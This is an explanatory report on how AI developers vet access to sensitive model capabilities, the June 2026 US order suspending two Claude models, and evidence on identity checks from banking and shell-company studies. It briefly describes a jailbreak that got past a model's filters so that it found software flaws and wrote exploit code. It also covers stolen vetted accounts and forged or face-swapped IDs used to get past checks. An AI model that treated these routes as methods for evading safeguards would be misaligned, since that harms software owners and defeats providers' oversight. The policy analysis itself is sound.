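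The developers still decide who can use their models' most sensitive abilities, even when customers buy through a cloud provider. To get access, a business that uses Claude through Microsoft must open a free Anthropic account, go through verification and link its Microsoft account. An administrator runs a command that proves control of the account, and Anthropic can then approve the right customer. Amazon and Google customers go through a similar process. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both Daybreak tiers on Amazon's Bedrock service, but customers still need OpenAI's approval.

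Anthropic normally requires human review of requests that its automated systems flag, and Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Most Bedrock customers therefore can't use the Cyber Verification Program there, even if they can prove who they are.

For ordinary business use, the big companies' tools instead let a customer choose which of its employees can use a model. IT Brew notes that Google gives administrators controls for its Gemini app, and that Microsoft connects its Azure OpenAI service to the login systems that companies already use. If Tessaly were the customer, its own managers would make that choice.

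The main checks compare as follows:

| Check | What triggers it | Evidence required | Who performs it | What it unlocks | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organization verification | A request to use a locked product or model | Company details, a person's ID or both | OpenAI and an outside ID checker | Certain models and features | Retry or appeal only where the product allows it |
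| OpenAI Daybreak | An application | ID and a hardware key for individuals; business details and planned work for companies | OpenAI, with Persona for business checks | Fewer refusals, and specialised models under Red | Retry only where offered; support staff can't override |
| Anthropic identity verification | Certain capabilities, routine checks, or safety and legal concerns | ID and perhaps a selfie; also company details for a business | Persona, with help from Anthropic if it fails | Certain capabilities | Several attempts, then a help form |
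| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | An application | Identity, security work and safeguards; proof of expertise for higher tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Fewer blocks on security work, and Mythos models | Reapply after seven days |
| Security tiers through a cloud company | An application to the model's developer | The developer's usual evidence, plus a linked cloud account for Claude | The developer | The same tiers, where the cloud supports them | The developer's usual procedure |

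### Are tiers better than one rule for everyone?

Most AI users never ask a model to attack a computer network, so a provider with tiered verification can leave them alone and focus its checks on the few who do. With one rule for everybody, it would have to demand strong proof of identity from students, block security professionals, or give anonymous users access to the most dangerous capabilities.

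Anthropic's newest models show that ordinary users may lose little from access restrictions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Vetted life scientists can apply to a separate program. The restrictions mainly hurt people who do legitimate work in a restricted field but can't qualify for access, such as an independent tester who needs Red Team Access and isn't part of a company.

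An attacker can get around tiered checks by stealing or borrowing a vetted account, which is worth more than an ordinary one. If one vetted user in 1,000 lost control of an account each year, a full 75-person Red Team group would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one loss in a year, and 200 such groups together could expect about 15 losses.

Both companies have tried to make theft harder. Hardware keys stop a thief who has only a password, and a list of approved internet addresses makes a stolen API key useless elsewhere. Anthropic currently makes Defense users replace API keys at least every seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to look for flaws in a target's software. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing these keys in the Defense tier. On its main API console, users in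 the two higher tiers must already turn them off.

None of this stops an intruder who takes over an employee's computer after the employee has logged in, because the requests would come from the employee's account and the company's address. It also doesn't stop an employee from running a search for a friend, or from lending someone both their password and their hardware key.

Providers therefore still have to monitor what vetted users do. Anthropic requires participants in its security program to let it retain data for monitoring, with exceptions for some organisations. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. If a stolen account at a bank that only tests its own systems suddenly attacked a hospital, the change might stand out. A stolen account at a security testing firm would be much harder to spot, because the firm attacks a different client's systems every week. Anthropic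 partly addresses this by requiring firms to get separate approval before using its security tiers for clients.

The risk of account theft is a good reason to limit each account to the abilities its user needs, but a weaker reason to abandon tiers. A provider can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, whereas if everyone had the same abilities, it would have to take them away from defenders too. An attacker can also wait for open-weight models, which don't require a vetted account and have recently been only about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

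## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. API providers ordinarily check things that a customer can easily show, such as a company number or a face that matches a passport photo. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign persons, so it switched both models off for everyone.

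### What happened

The two models are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block hacking requests, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

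The government learned of Amazon's findings, and at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a license to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

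Anthropic took the models offline that evening. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

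### "Is informed" letters

BIS usually creates a new license requirement by publishing a rule. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it publishes a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign person in the world.

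The letters are also faster than ordinary licensing because fewer officials have to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

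Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

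That regulation is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. Giving a programmer in Toronto access to the models doesn't obviously help Russian military intelligence, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian.

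Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Their twelve questions appear in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

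### Is using a model an export?

The deemed-export rule covers releases of controlled technology inside the United States. It applies to a French engineer in San Francisco only if the model is controlled technology and letting the engineer use it counts as a "release".

The argument is strongest for Anthropic's own staff, because some of them work directly with the model's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But he warns that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

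A customer's foreign employee sees only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's essay argues that this probably isn't a release, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count unless it reveals the technology. Mayer Brown notes that BIS still has its old opinions exempting cloud services posted on its website. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many lawmakers think BIS doesn't yet have power over remote access.

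Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access might amount to a slow release of the technology if a developer can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay responds that the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code, even though programmers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from it.

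Rozenshtein raises the second reply, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop restricted hacking tools. That would be a reason to control those answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their use for summarising X-ray reports.

Under the existing rules, Commerce has a good case for applying the order to staff who handle the weights and a weak one for applying it to ordinary customers. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Legion employs developers who work from Canada, and it lost access to the model because of the order, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. A week later, Commerce withdrew the restriction Legion had asked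 the court to block, so the question may stay open until BIS sends another such letter.

BIS avoided the problem in its remote-access rule that November by regulating the supply of chips instead of their use.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the information the company collects about account holders, including their name, email address, phone number, payment details and a location estimated from their IP address. The list does not include citizenship.

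Citizenship alone wouldn't have been enough either. In export law, a "foreign person" is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or an organisation that isn't incorporated in the United States. The letter also covered exports to any foreign destination, whoever received them. For five possible users, this works out as follows:

| User | Did Anthropic need a license? | What an ordinary account would show |
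|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Chicago | No | American location and bank card |
| French citizen in Chicago with a green card | No | American location and bank card |
| French citizen in Chicago on a student visa | Yes | American location and bank card |
| American citizen visiting Berlin | Apparently yes, because Berlin is abroad | German location, American bank card |
| Canadian developer in Toronto using an American employer's account | Yes | The employer's details, and perhaps a Canadian location |

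Anthropic could have used location to block most users abroad, but not to tell the three people in Chicago apart. If 2% of a million US users were foreign persons, a location block would have let all 20,000 of them through, and Anthropic would have risked a penalty for each.

Asking for ID would often have failed to show whether a user was a foreign national. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that most states' driving licences don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A French passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card or is also an American citizen. Anthropic would have needed a US passport, a green card or something equivalent from every user, and many Americans don't have a passport.

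Business customers were harder still, because Anthropic deals with the company and the company decides who uses the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for foreign employees and contractors who could reach the models through internal tools, sales platforms or autonomous agents. Some integrations switch automatically to the newest model, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without knowing it.

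Suppose a Boston company uses an AI agent to review its code overnight. A Canadian wrote the agent's instructions, an American pays for the account, and an Indian engineer on a work visa reads the results. The agent has no nationality, and it isn't obvious which of these people counts as the user. The cautious approach is to count all of them, but Anthropic would know only about the account.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. A complete shutdown put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have. With more time, Anthropic might have reopened the models to companies willing to certify that only US persons would use them, since firms that handle military technology already restrict some work this way. But the letter arrived on a Friday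 evening, took effect immediately and threatened criminal penalties. With hundreds of millions of users, Anthropic could comply safely that night only by shutting the models down completely.

As a result, Americans lost access to models they could legally use. Froman (2026), who was one of them, makes this point in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. A supplier that doesn't record an attribute can't enforce a rule based on it overnight, so it has to block everyone or guess. To make a nationality rule workable, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic time to collect that information, specify what counted as proof, and decide whose nationality mattered when many people shared an account.

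The second letter avoided the problem by exempting a list of about 100 organisations instead of relying on nationality. Anthropic could easily recognise these organisations, and the exemption included their foreign employees, so nobody had to check passports. This worked for a model with few customers, but Commerce couldn't have listed everyone who used Fable 5.

Even a perfect nationality check would have been a crude way to keep the models from Chinese or Russian intelligence. If Tessaly Imaging, the hypothetical X-ray company with a parent in Shenzhen, set up a Delaware subsidiary staffed by Americans, neither the subsidiary nor its staff would be foreign persons under the order, although Anthropic's own ownership rule would bar them. A Canadian nurse on a work visa at a Boston hospital, however, would be a foreign person.

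### The "Verification Data" clause

While the models were offline, some users noticed that Anthropic was about to change its privacy policy to allow identity checks. They suspected the company planned to bring Fable 5 back for people who could prove they were American.

ConductAtlas (2026), which compares the new policy with the January version, reproduces the clause. It begins, "In certain circumstances, we may ask you to verify your age or identity." For users who agree, Anthropic may collect:

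- an image of a government ID and the information on it, such as the ID number and date of birth;
- a photo or video of the user;
- facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software uses to compare it with another image;
- the result, such as whether the user is above a required age.

The clause took effect on 8 July, but Anthropic published it on 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter and a day before it released the models. Gizmodo traces Anthropic's plans for checking ages back further, to December 2025, when the company announced that it would close the accounts of people under 18. Anthropic announced its identity checks with Persona in April. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the change affected only a small subset of users and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

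The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes the timing as hard to separate from Anthropic's wider disputes with Washington. Anthropic had been talking with the government about AI security since the spring, so officials' concerns could have influenced its thinking about identity. But there is no direct evidence of that, and the dates show that the order didn't cause the clause.

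The clause also wouldn't have solved the problem. It mentions age and identity but not nationality, though a passport image would reveal at least one citizenship. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) says the changes cover only its Free, Pro and Max plans. Team, Enterprise and API customers come under other terms, so the clause wouldn't have covered the Canadian developers at Legion.

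### Was there a good security reason?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein relays. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and, by his account, turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

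Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and said the flaws found were minor and already known. After two more weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

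If that is right, Chinese hackers could get at home anything the order kept from them. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and neither Amazon's report nor the government's analysis is public. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

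The risk, whatever its size, had little to do with nationality. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order left Americans legally free to use a model that the government thought was unsafe. Anthropic's fix was a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also rejects more harmless coding requests. Just Security's article plausibly suggests that Commerce restricted access by nationality because, without broader safety rules for AI, it may have had no tool except an export order.

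Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein, writing three days after Lutnick's letter, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Less than two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit a model, which suggests that the administration's concerns weren't only about Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

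### From one letter to a licensing system

Commerce lifted the restrictions with conditions. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on future model releases. If Anthropic doesn't meet these conditions, Commerce can bring back the license requirement. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

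OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it first released them to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the federal government and quotes OpenAI's view that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

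Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events together amount to licensing. The June executive order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But after Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks, any developer would think hard before refusing a government request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement.

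The argument is persuasive about developers' incentives, and Kessler's testimony supports it. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the path in the executive order. But the argument is weaker as a description of the law. A developer that releases a model without consulting anyone breaks no licensing rule unless BIS has already sent it a letter, and BIS might lose in court if it tried to control ordinary access again.

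A formal licensing system would also include published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. Kessler expected more rules on model releases but told lawmakers that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, leaving it unclear which models it covers.

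The secrecy matters for customers too, because the government can now influence who gets a new model first. Under the executive order, officials and developers together identify "trusted partners" for early access, and Lutnick reserved the right to change his list for Mythos 5 at any time. Conner gives the example of an administration secretly approving one political party's national committee before an election and leaving out the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. But a hospital or small security company that wants early access can't look up the criteria, and may never learn why if it is left out.

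## How well identity checks work: evidence from banking, company formation and online services

Commerce's June order called for a check that Anthropic could not carry out overnight. Suppliers can carry out most of the other checks that governments and companies have proposed, but they can follow every step and still admit the wrong people. There is very little evidence on how often this happens to AI suppliers, but much more from banking and company formation, where many governments have required similar checks for decades.

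### What a good test would measure

A good test of an identity check would measure how many bad customers the check stops, how many honest ones it refuses, and how many of the bad ones then get what they wanted elsewhere. Suppose 100 hackers and 10,000 honest customers apply to a cloud provider, which stops 90 of the hackers and refuses 1 percent of the honest customers. The provider has refused 100 honest customers, more than the number of hackers it stopped. If 80 of the 90 hackers rent from a competitor the next day, the check has kept only 10 hackers from getting a server.

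Nobody appears to have published a test like this of sign-up at a cloud provider or GPU-rental company, or even a simpler one that sends invented customers to many providers and counts how many providers ask for ID. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows that many bad customers got past its sign-up checks, but not what share of those who tried were successful.

### Global Shell Games

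Around 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for other people. As *Global Shell Games* describes, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, each asking for a shell company, which is a company with no real business of its own. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is very useful for hiding bribes or evading sanctions. International standards require authorities to be able to find the owner, but in practice they can do so only if the firm that formed the company asked for identification.

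The researchers invented 21 consultants and chose at random which version of the email each firm received. Every consultant wanted lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality, and nearly all asked which identity documents the firm needed. In the low-risk version, he came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The main variations were:

- **Corruption risk.** The consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement.
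- **Terrorism risk.** He was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- **Rules.** He mentioned that the Financial Action Task Force, the international standard-setter, requires identification.
- **Penalties.** He also mentioned possible penalties or, when writing to American firms, enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.
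- **Extra payment.** He offered to pay more for confidentiality.

A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48 percent of replies, firms were willing to go ahead with weaker identification or none, including 22 percent in which they asked for none. The other 52 percent includes replies from firms that refused the business, and counts in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) imply that firms asked for a certified copy in only about a quarter of all replies.

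The next table gives shares of all emails sent, including unanswered ones. The researchers ran the American part as a separate experiment, in which 77 percent of emails got no reply.

| Version of the email | No ID needed, US | No ID needed, international | Certified ID required, international | Refused, international | No reply, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.1% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
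| Corruption risk | 10.1% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Rules | 9.8% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Penalties | 7.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment | Not tested | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to ask for certified ID, and hardly changed how likely they were to offer an untraceable company. Untraceable offers to the apparent terrorist fell by more than a third internationally and by almost half in the US, mostly because fewer firms replied. Among the international firms that did reply, 37 percent asked him for certified ID, only slightly more than the 34 percent that asked the low-risk consultant.

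A firm that doesn't reply may be quietly refusing a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk.

Telling firms about the rules made no clear difference, which suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem. Mentioning the IRS cut untraceable offers by American firms from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, although Findley and colleagues say in their summary that mentioning penalties didn't help. Firms seem to have taken an agency that can punish them more seriously than an international body. When offered extra money, fewer firms asked for certified ID, but fewer also offered to skip ID altogether, though the second change could be chance.

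A customer would have to email an average of about 12 firms in the international sample to be offered an untraceable company. The average was about 8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No firm in the study from Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Several places that regulate company-formation firms had near-perfect records, while the US didn't regulate them. This is the most hopeful result for AI suppliers because it suggests that firms can check identities reliably when a regulator makes them, even in places that earn a lot from selling companies.

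The researchers never bought a company, since signing the forms in a false name would have been a crime. Some firms that offered to skip ID might have asked for it later.

### Later tests, and banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their rules. The share of emails that led to an untraceable offer rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, possibly because some firms had become more cautious. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the list of firms had changed. The results show no sign of the improvement that the new rules were meant to bring, though they are not strong enough to conclude that things got worse.

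One possible reason is that the new public registers of company owners recorded what owners declared without requiring proof. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. If a cloud provider used a register like this to check who owns Tessaly, the hypothetical company with a parent in Shenzhen, it would only be comparing what Tessaly told the provider with what Tessaly told the register.

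National rules seem to make some difference to compliance. Findley and colleagues compared the 2010–11 results with a score for how strict each country's laws were on paper in 2010. The score accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how well firms complied. Stricter countries may also differ in other ways that affect compliance.

Banks ought to do better than company-formation firms, because they are larger than most of them and usually face closer supervision. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks by registering a dozen real shell companies around the world, some of them risky-looking, and sending more than 15,000 emails asking 5,000 banks for accounts. The emails mentioned different amounts of revenue. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) concludes that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The abstract of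 the same researchers' *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* is milder, calling banks "moderately responsive to risk" but saying the effects were small.

Higher revenue didn't change the banks' behaviour either. The researchers suggest that banks may mostly follow routines instead of assessing each customer. If so, this is a problem for risk-based rules like the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers, which depend on staff noticing which customers need a closer look.

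Researchers could run a similar experiment on cloud providers, using a few real companies and carefully varied applications for chips. It would show whether a provider treats a company with a parent in Shenzhen differently from one without.

### How much criminal money the rules intercept

A firm can check identities properly without hindering criminals much. Other research therefore looks at results, usually by estimating how much criminal money governments confiscate.

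*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the best-known low estimate, that the rules reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1 percent. The basic calculation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), divides the about $3 billion that authorities recover each year by the about $3 trillion that criminals make. Pol uses this "interception rate" as a rough measure of whether the rules disrupt serious crime, as ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations* explains.

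Other estimates are higher, though still low. Europol, the EU's police agency, cites a UN estimate that authorities seize and freeze less than 1 percent of laundered money worldwide. Europol estimated that authorities in the EU froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent, according to Statewatch's *EU: Crime pays well, says Europol report*. A later Europol report still put the share below 2 percent a year, according to *New Europol report shines light on multi billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023).

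All these figures depend on guesses about how much money criminals make. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* puts annual profits in nine EU criminal markets between €92 billion and €188 billion. The same seizures would give an interception rate about twice as high at the low end of that range as at the high end. But even if the estimates were wrong by that much, criminals would still keep most of the money.

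A more serious objection is that the rate doesn't measure how well the checks work. If a bank refuses to open an account for a drug dealer, the check has worked, but no money has been confiscated. If the police find cash in the dealer's car, the seizure can count toward the rate even though no bank was involved.

### Deterrence and costly detours

The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that anti-money-laundering (AML) rules also work by forcing criminals to use expensive routes. Its example comes from Dutch police investigations of six people who coordinated the smuggling of drug money to Colombia.

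1. A typical courier carried €300,000 in a specially built part of a suitcase.
2. Exchanging small banknotes for €500 notes cost 3 percent, and the courier took another 2 to 3 percent.
3. After flights, intercepted couriers, the coordinator's pay and the broker's profit, the total came to 10 to 15 percent, or €30,000 to €45,000 per trip.
4. A bank transfer would have cost about 0.5 percent, or €1,500.

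The difference works like a tax on crime and may put some of the least profitable traffickers out of business. But readers of the post raised good objections. Six cases of cash smuggling can't show how many other traffickers used a bank, and the researchers who studied the police files called their own explanation for the smugglers' choice highly speculative. Much of the money also went to other criminals, so criminals as a group lost less than the individual traffickers did.

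*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), a much broader review, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. This suggests that making the system more elaborate hasn't added much, but it doesn't quite refute the argument about detours. If banks' checks have kept the cost of moving some drug money 10 percent higher since the 1990s, they could still be doing some good even though that cost hasn't risen further.

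The banks' own behaviour explains part of the disappointing record. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises the review, reports that nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines for money-laundering violations, and that many cases involved the board of directors. The fines don't seem to hurt banks' share prices. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* cites TD Bank, which agreed to pay $3 billion. Better identity software would help a supplier whose checks can't catch anyone, but not one that ignores its own checks because a customer is profitable.

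### Records for investigators

Nazzari and Reuter do find that the system helps investigators. In the US, the suspicious-activity reports that banks and casinos file often support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence. Such a report can be useful even if the bank has already let the money through.

However, more reports don't necessarily lead to more convictions. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared report volumes in EU countries with convictions one to five years later. In simpler comparisons, more reports were associated with more convictions later. The link weakened and became statistically insignificant once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected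 all of them. Reports and convictions may both have been rising for some other reason.

This is consistent with the American evidence, because a good report can help a case even when thousands of bad ones waste investigators' time. It is also a reason not to judge a compute reporting scheme by how many reports it produces.

### Forged documents and swapped faces

Findley and colleagues tested whether firms asked for a passport, but not whether they would have spotted a fake one. Spotting fakes matters more now that software can produce convincing images of documents and faces. An online identity check typically compares a photo of an ID with a selfie or short video of the applicant. A fraudster can alter the image of the ID, hold a mask or screen up to the camera, or replace the camera's feed with a face-swapped video.

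In 2022 the security company Sensity tested ten commercial identity-checking products with face-swapped video and reported that nine were vulnerable. In 2024 the news site 404 Media showed that a computer-generated picture of an ID, sold online for $15, could pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Trials by the US Department of Homeland Security found that remote identity-checking products varied widely in performance, so a supplier's use of such a product is weak evidence of how good its checks are.

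Identity-checking companies also publish figures on the fraud they detect. Entrust reported a 244 percent rise in digital document forgeries in 2024. A rise like this means that attempts are increasing or detection is improving, but the figures leave out every forgery that succeeded. The companies have a product to sell, as does Sensity, which makes deepfake detectors. Both fakes and detectors have improved since these tests, so the nine-out-of-ten result is a poor guide to today's products.

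In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found in evaluations that AI systems could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. Models released since then are much more capable and may do better.

Even a weak check can make fake accounts more expensive. Many services send a code to a phone number, and some sellers will receive the code for a fee. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked these fees for a year, until July 2025. The average was about $0.26 for an American number and $4.93 for a Japanese one, a gap they attributed partly to stricter rules on SIM cards. At those prices, phone verification for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,000 with American numbers or $118,000 with Japanese ones. The stricter rules would be an obstacle to a petty spammer, but a company that trains large AI models could easily afford either sum.

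### How far this carries over to compute

A refused customer can try another supplier, so the number of suppliers affects how well checks work. Suppose each supplier has an independent 8.4 percent chance of not asking for ID, the rate at which firms in the international sample offered untraceable companies. Someone who tries five suppliers has a 36 percent chance of finding one that doesn't ask, and someone who tries 60 is almost certain to. Few suppliers can host a frontier training run, so even mediocre checks might stop some of the largest customers, though probably not a hacker who needs one server.

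AI suppliers also make bigger sales than company-formation firms. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Tessaly's 500 chips for three months would cost about $2.2 million, while a shell company may cost only a few hundred dollars. A cloud provider can therefore afford to check Tessaly much more closely than a company-formation firm can check someone who emails it, but the provider also loses more money by refusing a customer. It is mildly reassuring that the banks in the experiment didn't become less strict when a customer mentioned more revenue, though an email is a weak test of how a sales team responds to the offer of a large deposit. Megaspeed was able to buy its chips despite its lack of revenue.

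The biggest difference is timing, because police can confiscate a launderer's house years after the crime. Jensen and colleagues looked for convictions up to five years after the reports. A three-month training run would be over long before then, and nobody can confiscate every copy of a model. Comparing interception rates is therefore also misleading, since police who seize half of a gang's money have still taken that half, while a developer blocked in one of two attempts to train the same dangerous model still has the model if the other attempt succeeds.

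Costly detours around identity checks are most likely to deter customers with little money. A 15 percent surcharge on Tessaly's rental would be about $320,000, which a large robot maker could easily pay. Some Chinese companies have already gone to the trouble of renting abroad through new subsidiaries. Delay may deter such developers more than cost would, because a model that is six months late has lost much of its advantage.

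After a training run has finished, records can still help investigators find out who has the model and help other suppliers recognise the same people next time. How useful they are depends on the quality of the original check. If Tessaly's managing director used a genuine passport, investigators have someone to question, but if it was forged, they have only the payments and log-ins.

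## Privacy, exclusion and cost, and designs that reduce them

Investigators can use a customer's passport scan only if someone has kept it, but thieves may be able to use a stored scan too. Identity checks also shut out some honest people, cost small suppliers more per customer than large ones, and can reveal to a government who is computing what.

### Stolen identity documents

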